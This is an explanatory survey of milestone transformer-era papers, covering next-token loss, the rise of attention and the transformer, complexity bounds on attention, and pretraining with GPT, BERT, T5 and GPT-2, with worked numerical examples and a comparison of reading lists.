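# The milestone papers of the transformer era and what they show about large language models

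## What a language model is and which papers count as milestones

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The user's question is the beginning of a text, and the answer is the continuation that the model produces. Most of the techniques behind these models date from 2014 or later, and researchers usually tell the history of those techniques through a few dozen papers, starting with one on machine translation. Reading lists and university courses include many of the same papers, so they have become something like a canon.

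### Predicting the next token

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) gives the example "Thanks for all the", where the model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other possible next word, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

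Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is an identity of probability theory and requires no assumptions about language, so a program that predicts only one token at a time is also a model of entire sentences and documents.

Loss measures how good the predictions are. Suppose the text is "Thanks for all the fish" and, after "Thanks", a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, here 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is the average of the four, 1.21. If the model had given "fish" a probability of 1/2, the loss would have been 0.87. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Instructors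 at Calvin University explain loss to students as "surprise". Older papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example it is about 3.4, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

During training, a program makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss on a large body of text. According to Raschka's *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is roughly six per parameter for each token, or about 3 × 10²³ in total for GPT-3.

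The context window is the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, illustrates it with a window of two words and the sentence "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things". When the model predicts "upon", it can use only "freedom depends", because "intellectual" is outside the window.

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches it to predict text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions from many subjects. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The editors of Latent Space, a newsletter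 and podcast for software engineers, remarked in 2025 that this was happening faster and faster.

### Language models before 2014

For a long time, language models were based on counting words. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from how often that word followed the previous few words, usually two, in a body of text. It cannot use much more context because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues calculated in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003) that a full table for ten-word sequences over a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need 10⁵⁰ − 1 numbers. Counting also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so having "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in the training text does not raise the probability of "A dog was running in a room".

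Bengio and colleagues gave each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers, and fed the vectors of the preceding words into a small neural network that calculated how likely each word in the vocabulary was to come next. Training adjusted the vectors and the network together. Words that play similar roles should then end up with similar vectors. Since a small change in the network's input makes only a small change in its output, training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of corresponding sentences about a dog. Their contribution was to make word vectors and neural language models work together on real text at what was then a large scale. They acknowledged that both ideas already existed.

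On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English, the best word-counting model had a perplexity of 312, 24% higher than the new system's 252. On a larger collection of Associated Press news, the gap was about 8%. The new system averaged the predictions of the network and a three-word counting model, with equal weight on each. The same network alone scored 276 on the Brown corpus, so a good part of the gain came from combining two methods that made different mistakes. The news experiment took three weeks on 40 processors to make five passes over 14 million words. Its network had about 12 million parameters, and GPT-3 has nearly 15,000 times as many.

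The paper's influence came late. Gundersen quotes researchers who wrote in 2010 and 2012 that n-gram models still dominated in practice, partly because neural models took weeks to train. Opinion shifted after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In outline, though, current models are still trained as Bengio and colleagues described, by predicting the next word, measuring the loss and adjusting the parameters. A Boston University course in autumn 2025 assigned their paper for its first class and the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all later models use, for the next.

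### Which papers recur on reading lists

There is no official list of milestone papers, but the choices made in six reading lists can be compared. Raschka compiled one in 2023 for machine learning researchers and practitioners. Yan's *Language Modeling Reading List (to Start Your Paper Club)*, published in January 2024, has 51 items from a weekly reading group among friends. The editors of Latent Space picked about fifty papers for engineers who build products. Trendshift's *Awesome-LLM*, a copy of a list from the code-sharing site GitHub, has a "Milestone Papers" table with some sixty entries, the last from January 2025. The fifth list comes from *CS291K*, a course that the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), taught in spring 2026. The sixth is Turing Post's version of the list that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supposedly gave the game developer John Carmack.

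In the table, "extra" marks a paper that the compilers mention only as optional or further reading. "Later" marks a paper that came out after the list or, for the Sutskever list, after its newest entry.

| Paper | Raschka, 2023 | Yan, 2024 | Latent Space, 2025 | Trendshift, 2025 | UCSB, 2026 | Sutskever list, from Turing Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (translation), 2014 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
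| Transformer (network design), 2017 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT (pretraining), 2018 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| BERT (pretraining), 2018 | yes | yes | extra | yes | no | no |
| GPT-2 (pretraining), 2019 | extra | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Scaling laws (size and loss), 2020 | no | yes | extra | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-3 (prompting), 2020 | extra | yes | yes | yes | yes | later |
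| LoRA (cheap fine-tuning), 2021 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | later |
| Chain of thought (written reasoning), 2022 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | later |
| InstructGPT (human feedback), 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | later |
| Chinchilla (size and data), 2022 | yes | yes | extra | yes | no | later |
| ReAct (agents), 2022 | no | no | yes | no | yes | later |
| Constitutional AI (AI feedback), 2022 | yes | yes | no | no | no | later |
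| Toolformer (tool calls), 2023 | no | no | extra | no | yes | later |
| Reflexion (self-critique), 2023 | no | no | no | no | yes | later |
| DPO (preference training), 2023 | later | yes | yes | yes | yes | later |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model), 2025 | later | later | yes | yes | yes | later |

The clearest milestones are the papers on the transformer, GPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Only Latent Space's list omits the transformer paper, and its editors say they left it out because everyone else already starts there and most engineers will not need it at work. DeepSeek-R1 and DPO, a simpler way of training on human preferences, are on every list recent enough to include them, and LoRA is on four of the six. Histories usually treat DPO and LoRA as refinements, but reading lists partly reflect what practitioners need to use.

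Agreement is much weaker on agents and self-critique, and it has changed over time. The chain-of-thought paper came out in January 2022, but it is missing from the lists of 2023 and early 2024 and appears on all three later ones. This is probably because its standing rose when companies began to build models around written-out reasoning, though the earlier compilers may have cared more about architecture and training. A 2026 reading list from the University of Crete starts with chain of thought and includes neither the transformer paper nor any GPT paper. Raschka's *LLM Research Papers* (2026), a list of new work from January to May, leans towards reasoning and reinforcement learning, with more on agents and tools than the year before.

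The lists are also not independent of one another. Latent Space's editors started from *AI Canon*, a list the investment firm a16z published in 2023, and anyone who compiles a list today has probably read several others. Six lists that agree are therefore weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be.

The Sutskever list is the most famous of them but the least useful for this purpose. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, Carmack recalled asking Sutskever for reading and receiving "like 40 research papers" with the promise that they held "90% of what matters today". Sutskever has never published the list, according to Manning's *What Did Ilya See?*, a chapter of a book about the list. The version in circulation comes from an OpenAI researcher who claimed to have compiled it. It has 27 items, so even if it is genuine, about a third is missing. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Ilya's Papers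 to Carmack* dates the original to 2019 and reports that Facebook's email servers apparently wiped it, while Turing Post gives 2020. The newest item is the scaling-law paper of January 2020, so the list predates most of the canon. It is an odd guide to language models even for its time, because it includes image recognition, speech and complexity theory but omits GPT and BERT, which had both been out for more than a year.

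### What citations add

Citation counts are a different kind of evidence because they come from thousands of authors rather than a few compilers. In April 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked this century's 25 most-cited papers, using five databases that cover tens of millions of papers. The transformer paper came seventh and the AlexNet paper eighth, as the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars among the 25 most* reports. A paper on residual networks, a way of training very deep networks for image recognition, came first. Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it could become the most-cited paper of all time by 2030.

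The blogger chhsu135 (2025), in *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*, counts nine of the ranked papers as AI. Only the transformer paper among them is about processing language. GPT-3, BERT and InstructGPT are all absent, but this is weak evidence against their importance. Authors cite work they find worth mentioning, often because they used it, so software papers collect many citations. Two of the nine describe software packages for statistics and machine learning, and EMBL's *The usefulness of tools* notes that DESeq2, a program for analysing gene activity, ranks 18th. Citations also take years to build up, and they leave out whatever companies do with a paper without publishing. The ranking confirms that the transformer paper reached far beyond its own field, but it doesn't show which later papers mattered most to language models or whether their findings were right.

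### The usual story

Teachers and compilers arrange these papers in an order that suggests how the field developed. Raschka's headings in 2023 ran from architecture through scaling to alignment, and the Santa Barbara course of 2026 adds reasoning and agents. In the usual account, the transformer gave researchers a network that they could train on far more text than before. Pretraining made it a general predictor of text, and scaling laws gave companies a reason to build much larger models. A model the size of GPT-3 could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Training on human feedback then turned such models into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT. Chain-of-thought prompts got models to write out intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning later trained them to do so at length. Tool calls connected models to search engines, calculators and other software,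 which let them act on problems as well as write about them.

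## Attention and the transformer, 2014 to 2017

Attention and the transformer both came out of research on machine translation. Attention computes a weighted average over the words of a text, with new weights for each word the network processes. Researchers added it to existing translation networks in 2014. In 2017 a group at Google created the transformer by removing most of the older components around attention.

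### Translation through a single vector

The translation networks of 2014 were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. One such network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a single vector, which had the same length however long the sentence was. A second, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector word by word.

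Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, because translations got much worse as sentences got longer. Their encoder kept one vector for every source word. It ran two recurrent networks over the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and joined their states at word j into a vector hⱼ that described the word and its surroundings. Before the decoder produced its i-th word, a small extra network compared the decoder's state with each hⱼ and gave it a score eᵢⱼ. Two formulas then turned the scores into a vector cᵢ for the decoder to use:

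αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The first formula is softmax, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The second takes the weighted average. Both are smooth functions, so training could adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model, and nobody had to mark which French word corresponded to which English one. The network still learned sensible weights. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put its weight on "Area" first, then "Economic", then "European".

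The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. On English to French, the network without attention scored 17.82 and the one with attention scored 26.75, or 28.45 after longer training. Moses, a conventional system that pieced translations together from a table of phrases, scored 33.30. Much of that gap came from rare words, since the networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words. On sentences without unknown words, the longer-trained network with attention scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63. Attention also removed the decline in quality on long sentences. It may not explain all of the improvement, because the encoder with attention had two recurrent networks of 1,000 units rather than one.

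The fixed-length vector was also less of a bottleneck than later accounts suggest. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), released the same month, used a single fixed-length vector and reported a BLEU score of 34.8 on English to French, with no difficulty on long sentences. Its networks had several layers, so the two designs can't be compared directly from the papers' scores, but a large enough vector could evidently hold a long sentence.

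### Queries, keys and values

Recurrence had another drawback that attention alone did not fix. A recurrent network has to finish word 99 before it can start on word 100, because each hidden state depends on the one before. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and a chain of dependent steps leaves much of that capacity idle.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaced recurrence entirely with self-attention. In self-attention, the tokens of a text exchange information directly. Other researchers had already used it for reading comprehension and summarisation, usually alongside a recurrent network.

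Each token enters a layer as a vector, with 512 numbers in the standard version. The layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every token's key and then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys matched well. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

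Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is found by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. Softmax works on each row separately.

A small example uses the three tokens "the cat slept" and vectors of length 2. The numbers are invented; in a real model, training determines them.

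| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| slept | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |

To update "slept", take its query (2, 1) and compute the dot product with each key:

- the: 2×0 + 1×1 = 1
- cat: 2×2 + 1×0 = 4
- slept: 2×1 + 1×0 = 2

Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 2.83 and 1.41. The exponentials of these are 2.03, 16.92 and 4.11, which add up to 23.06, so the weights are 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18. The output is the weighted average of the values:

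0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 4) + 0.18 × (2, 2) ≈ (0.44, 3.29)

Most of the new information in "slept" therefore comes from "cat". A trained model might use a step like this to connect a verb with its subject.

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Without it, "cat" would have had a weight of 0.84 in the example, and the effect is much larger with long vectors. If the numbers in queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical score is around 8 in size. Two scores that differ by 8 give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes in the scores hardly alter the output, so training has almost no signal to follow. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done badly in earlier work.

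### The rest of the network

A single attention step produces one average per token, which blends relevant information from different positions. The transformer therefore runs eight attention steps, or heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of length 64, so eight heads take about as much computation as one full-sized head. The layer joins their outputs and mixes them with another learned matrix. In Vaswani and colleagues' tests, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads did slightly worse than eight.

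Attention alone takes no account of word order. Shuffling the keys together with their values does not change the sum, so each word would get the same result in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". To prevent this, the model adds a vector to each token that depends only on its position. The 2017 version computed these vectors from sine and cosine waves with wavelengths from about 6 to 63,000 positions. Position vectors learned during training worked equally well, but the researchers kept the waves because they might work on texts longer than any in the training data.

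After attention comes a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately with the same parameters:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Each layer of the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) has a feed-forward step, which expands the 512 numbers representing each token to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result back to 512. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward step transforms the information each token has received. Although the paper's title mentions only attention, the feed-forward step has about twice as many parameters as the attention step in each encoder layer.

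Each of the two steps has a residual connection, which adds the step's output to its input so that the original vector remains in the sum. Residual connections come from image-recognition networks, and they help with deep stacks because the training signal can pass through the additions unaltered. A normalisation step then brings the numbers back to a standard range. The full network has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Each decoder layer has an additional attention step that does the same job as the 2014 attention mechanism, taking its queries from the translation and its keys and values from the source sentence.

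The decoder must not use words it has not yet produced. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the example, "the" can use only itself, so its output is its own value, (1, 0). "Cat" has scores of 1 and 2 for the first two tokens, which become weights of 0.33 and 0.67 after scaling, and "slept" gets no weight.

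The mask also makes parallel training possible. During training the correct text is already known, so the program can feed it in all at once. Each position computes its prediction from the tokens up to that point, and one pass through the network yields a prediction and a penalty for every position. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 training examples without requiring 1,000 steps in sequence. Generation benefits less because the model needs each token before it can compute the next. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for later research.

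### What the 2017 experiments found

"Attention Is All You Need" is about translation, with one extra experiment on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model with 65 million parameters and a big one with 213 million. The training data contained 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French.

| Model | German, BLEU | French, BLEU | Operations, German | Operations, French |
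|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. The German result is more striking than the French one because even the base model beat every earlier system, after twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors. The big model took three and a half days. For German, it needed at least as much computation as the best earlier single model, and only the base model needed less. For French, the big model needed about a fifth as much as the best earlier single model. These computation figures are estimates based on training time and assumed processor speed. The French score is also slightly uncertain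 because the abstract and the results table give 41.8, but the text gives 41.0, which would put the model below the best ensemble.

In parsing, a four-layer transformer reached an F1 score of 91.3 when trained on only 40,000 sentences and 92.7 with more data. It beat most earlier parsers with hardly any tuning for the task, an early sign that the design was not specific to translation. The researchers did not train a general-purpose language model, and GPT-3 later used about 13,000 times as much training compute as the big transformer. They said they planned to apply the design to images, audio and video.

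### Who deserves the credit

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) lists its eight contributors as equal and in random order. A note in the paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. The dispute over who had the ideas first concerns older work.

In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi regards attention as a rediscovery of kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson published independently in 1964. Kernel smoothing estimates a function's value at a new point by averaging its known values at other points, with more weight on points that are similar. If the measure of similarity is the exponential of a dot product, this is the formula for attention, with the new point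 as the query, the known points as the keys and the function's values at those points as the values. Shalizi also objects to the name, because human attention is selective and this average gives some weight to everything. He credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing the connection first, in 2019.

Attention is mathematically a form of kernel smoothing. But a statistician smooths given data, while a transformer learns the vectors and the measure of similarity, and repeats the operation in each layer. Shalizi grants that the connection does not diminish the engineering, since people worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like a modern language model.

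Jürgen Schmidhuber, a long-time researcher of recurrent networks, claims priority for work of 1991 on fast-weight networks. In that design one network writes to the weights of another while both are running. In today's terms, it adds the product of a value vector and a key vector to a memory matrix M at every step, and reads the memory with a query:

M ← M + v kᵀ

M q = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q)

The last expression is attention without softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber set out the equivalence formally in 2021 for linear attention, a family of variants that drop softmax and need less computation. The claim is strong for those variants but weaker for the 2017 transformer, because softmax lets one good match dominate the average, which a sum of plain dot products cannot do. Vaswani and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's work on recurrent networks but not the fast-weight papers. They instead cite a line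 of work that runs through Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio.

### The cost of long texts

Attention compares every query with every key, so a text of n tokens requires n² comparisons in each head of each layer. That is a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. The causal mask removes only about half of them. This hardly mattered in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that a self-attention layer takes about n²d operations, where d is now the length of a token's full vector, and that a recurrent layer takes about nd². Attention therefore needs fewer operations when n is less than d. In their base model d was 512, and few sentences are longer than 512 tokens. The number of operations became a serious problem when developers wanted models to read whole books and code repositories.

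Standard attention takes time proportional to n², where n is the length of the input. Theorists have no unconditional proof that this much time is necessary. They have shown that an algorithm computing attention in time proportional to a lower power of n would also solve some other problem faster than most experts believe possible.

Many of these results assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the problem of logical satisfiability. Given n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false", the problem is to find values that satisfy every clause. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. SETH held that for clauses with up to k variables, the best possible exponent gets arbitrarily close to n as k grows. In October 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI systems found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n for any fixed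 k. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains how disproving the weaker hypothesis that the algorithm targeted also disproved SETH.

Any lower bound that rests on SETH alone is therefore no longer supported. This affects the bounds as stated in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) and part of a 2023 theorem by Alman and Song. They showed that for key vectors of length around log n, nearly exact attention takes almost linear time if the numbers in the queries and keys are small and, assuming SETH, close to n² time once those numbers exceed about √(log n). The fast algorithm needs no hypothesis, so only the near-n² lower bound is in question.

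Both proofs, however, derive their bounds on attention through an intermediate problem. Given two sets of n vectors of zeros and ones, with lengths proportional to log n, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first set has a dot product of zero with one from the second. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis (OVH) states that no algorithm can do this in much less than n² time. Huang and Chen (2026) point out in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that the attention bounds follow directly from OVH, so they remain theorems if OVH replaces the original premise.

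But SETH was a main reason to believe OVH. One can split the variables of a satisfiability problem into two halves, list every assignment for each half, and turn each assignment into a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each half, have a dot product of zero exactly when the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore give a fast algorithm for satisfiability. The reverse does not follow, so the refutation of SETH did not refute OVH. Huang and Chen still assumed OVH in November 2026.

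It now has weaker support. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), one version of SETH, for clauses of unlimited length, remains open. But the construction above needs one vector entry per clause, so that version doesn't obviously cover vectors as short as those in OVH. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a newer hypothesis about satisfiability, which has had much less scrutiny than SETH. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the refutations as a reason to seek bounds that need no hypothesis, but its bounds apply only to a weak class of circuits.

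None of this makes any model faster. Removing an argument that a fast algorithm is impossible does not produce one, and the new satisfiability algorithm has no practical use. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) traced the constants in OpenAI's proof. For problems with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

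Huang and Chen have a faster attention algorithm, which needs no unproved hypothesis and takes nearly linear time for vectors of length 2 or 3. Its advantage shrinks as vectors get longer. At the transformer's 64 numbers per head, its running time grows as the number of tokens to the power of about 1.94, compared with 2 for standard attention. For a million tokens, that would save a factor of 2.3, before counting overheads that their formula omits and that grow with vector length. In practice, the algorithm would compete with programs such as FlashAttention, which does the full calculation but uses the processor's memory more efficiently.

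The bounds also covered fewer cases than people sometimes assumed. According to *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026), earlier proofs ruled out fast methods only when the methods had to be extremely accurate or when queries and keys contained unrealistically large numbers. Whether a model could work with a rougher approximation was a separate question, which developers have mostly tried to answer by training models.

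### What later models keep

The transformer is still the standard design for language models in late 2026. The leading companies publish little about how their strongest models work, so the details come mainly from models with downloadable weights. These models keep self-attention, feed-forward networks, residual connections and the causal mask, but have dropped the encoder, a change that began with GPT.

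Most later transformer models have replaced the sine and cosine vectors that the original used to encode position. Su and colleagues introduced a common replacement, rotary position embedding, in 2021. It splits the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, so the attention score reflects how far apart two tokens are, regardless of where they appear in the text.

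Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many feed-forward networks instead of one and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This allows far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. Mixtures of experts predate the transformer. The best earlier single model in the translation table above was a recurrent network with a mixture of experts, and Shazeer worked on both that model and the transformer.

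Attention has changed less, and substitutes that need less computation remain controversial. Linear attention replaces the exponential in softmax with a product of two functions, one of the query and one of the key. The sum over earlier tokens then no longer depends on the current query, so the model can store it in a matrix of fixed size and update it once per token, much as in a fast-weight network. Computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. But a memory of fixed size must eventually lose details of a long enough text, a drawback that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio identified in 2014.

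Hybrid models use linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Moonshot AI reported in October 2025 that its Kimi Linear design, with three linear layers for each full one, did better than full attention under the same training conditions. It also cut the memory for stored keys and values by up to three quarters. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its early 2025 models but returned to full attention for MiniMax-M2 that October. Its engineers said the hybrids had looked as good on standard benchmarks but were weaker at complex reasoning in larger models.

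These are two companies' accounts of their own models, which differ in size, training data and type of linear attention, so they don't show which choice is better in general. Theory gives some reason to expect that a model loses some ability without full attention. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) argues that a transformer can perform certain tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a large set of documents, that no model using much less computation can. Its proof also depends on hypotheses like OVH, and it concerns worst cases that may be rare in ordinary text. Even the favourable results for Kimi Linear come from a model that kept full attention in a quarter of its layers.

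## Pretraining and fine-tuning with GPT, BERT and GPT-2, 2018 to 2019

Before 2018, researchers usually designed a separate network for each language task and trained it on hand-labelled examples. Often they reused only the word vectors from one task to the next. GPT and BERT, both from 2018, were transformers first trained to predict words in a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers could then adapt the whole network to a new task with one extra layer and a short round of fine-tuning. GPT-2, from 2019, could do some tasks without fine-tuning.

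### One network for many tasks

Labelled data is expensive to produce. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that became a standard benchmark, includes one task with about 393,000 training examples and another with only 2,500. Ordinary text needs no labels because it already contains the words the model has to predict.

Before GPT, two methods had already used language-model pretraining with recurrent networks. ELMo (Peters and colleagues, 2018) ran one language model forwards and another backwards over a text, and gave their internal vectors to a network designed for each task. ULMFiT (Howard and Ruder, 2018) fine-tuned the pretrained language model itself to classify texts.

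*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenAI's GPT, which applied the same approach to a transformer and a wider range of tasks. GPT kept only the transformer's decoder and removed the decoder's attention to a source sentence. It had 12 layers and about 117 million parameters, and learned to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books.

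To fine-tune GPT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers joined the two sentences with a separator. A new layer then converted the last token's vector into a probability for each label. They used the last token because the causal mask prevents earlier ones from drawing on the whole input. For multiple-choice questions, the model scored each answer together with the passage and the question. Fine-tuning minimised a combined loss:

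L = L_task + 0.5 × L_text

L_task is the penalty for wrong labels, and L_text is the usual next-token loss. Including L_text helped the model generalise. Three passes over the labelled data were usually enough.

GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with the previous best of 77.6%, and scored 59.0% on reading questions from school exams, compared with 53.3%. Radford and colleagues also tried carrying over only some of the pretrained layers. Each additional layer improved the results, so the network had learned more from pretraining than good word vectors.

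### Predicting the next word or a missing one

The sentence "The bank of the river was muddy" shows how GPT's training differs from BERT's. GPT predicts each word from the words before it, such as "bank" from "The" and "of" from "The bank". It has to predict "river" from only "The bank of the", so "future" would also be a reasonable guess. In BERT's training, "river" is hidden and the model is given "The bank of the ____ was muddy", which makes "future" very unlikely. Unlike GPT's, BERT's vector for "bank" can also reflect the later word "river", which shows which kind of bank is meant.

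*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the transformer's encoder, which has no causal mask. Next-token prediction would be trivial in such a network because the next token is already in the input, so *BERT* trained the model to recover a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens instead. The mask symbol never appears during fine-tuning, and a model that had learned to rely on it might do worse, so the paper replaced only 80% of the chosen tokens with the symbol, replaced 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. The model also learned to judge whether one passage really followed another. The training text was a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words.

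The table gives scores on three GLUE tasks and the average across eight. The smaller BERT is about the same size as GPT, and the larger one has 340 million parameters.

| Task | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| The same, with 2,500 training examples (RTE) | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
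| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Average of eight tasks | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

On SQuAD, a test in which a system marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, an ensemble of BERT models had an F1 score of 93.2, compared with 91.2 for humans. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer. On a version that included unanswerable questions, BERT scored 83.1 and humans scored 89.5.

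BERT had more training text than GPT, so these scores alone do not show that masking was better. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained two models of the same size on the same text, one to predict masked words and one to predict words from left to right. The masked model led by only 1.8 points on MNLI, but by 9 on paraphrase recognition and 10 on SQuAD. Adding a two-way recurrent network to the left-to-right model during fine-tuning reduced the SQuAD gap to 3 points.

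This comparison is a large part of why most researchers then preferred BERT's approach. For tasks that involve analysing a finished text, there seemed little reason to ignore half the context. Even in OpenAI's own GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues were unsure whether more data and a larger model could make up for the inefficiency of reading in one direction. But the comparison used small models and fine-tuned all of them, so it could not show how either method would perform at a much larger scale or without labelled examples.

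### Every task as text

Google's T5, which Raffel and colleagues introduced in October 2019, made even the extra layer for each task unnecessary. Its input and output are always text, and a prefix such as "translate English to German:" specifies the task. T5 classifies a pair of sentences by outputting a label such as "entailment", and rates their similarity by outputting a number such as "3.8". One network could therefore train on translation, summarising and classification with the same loss. McCann and colleagues had already trained a single model on ten tasks in a similar format in 2018.

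T5 kept both the encoder and the decoder of the original transformer. In pretraining, the encoder read a text with short stretches missing, and the decoder wrote the missing words. This combined BERT's use of context on both sides with the ability to generate text. Developers still fine-tuned T5 for most uses.

### GPT-2 without task training

While developing GPT-2, Radford and colleagues noticed that ordinary web pages contain many tasks together with their solutions. One page in their data quotes a French sentence and then gives its meaning as "I'm not a fool". A model has to translate the French to predict those English words well. They speculated that a large enough language model would learn such tasks because doing so improved its predictions.

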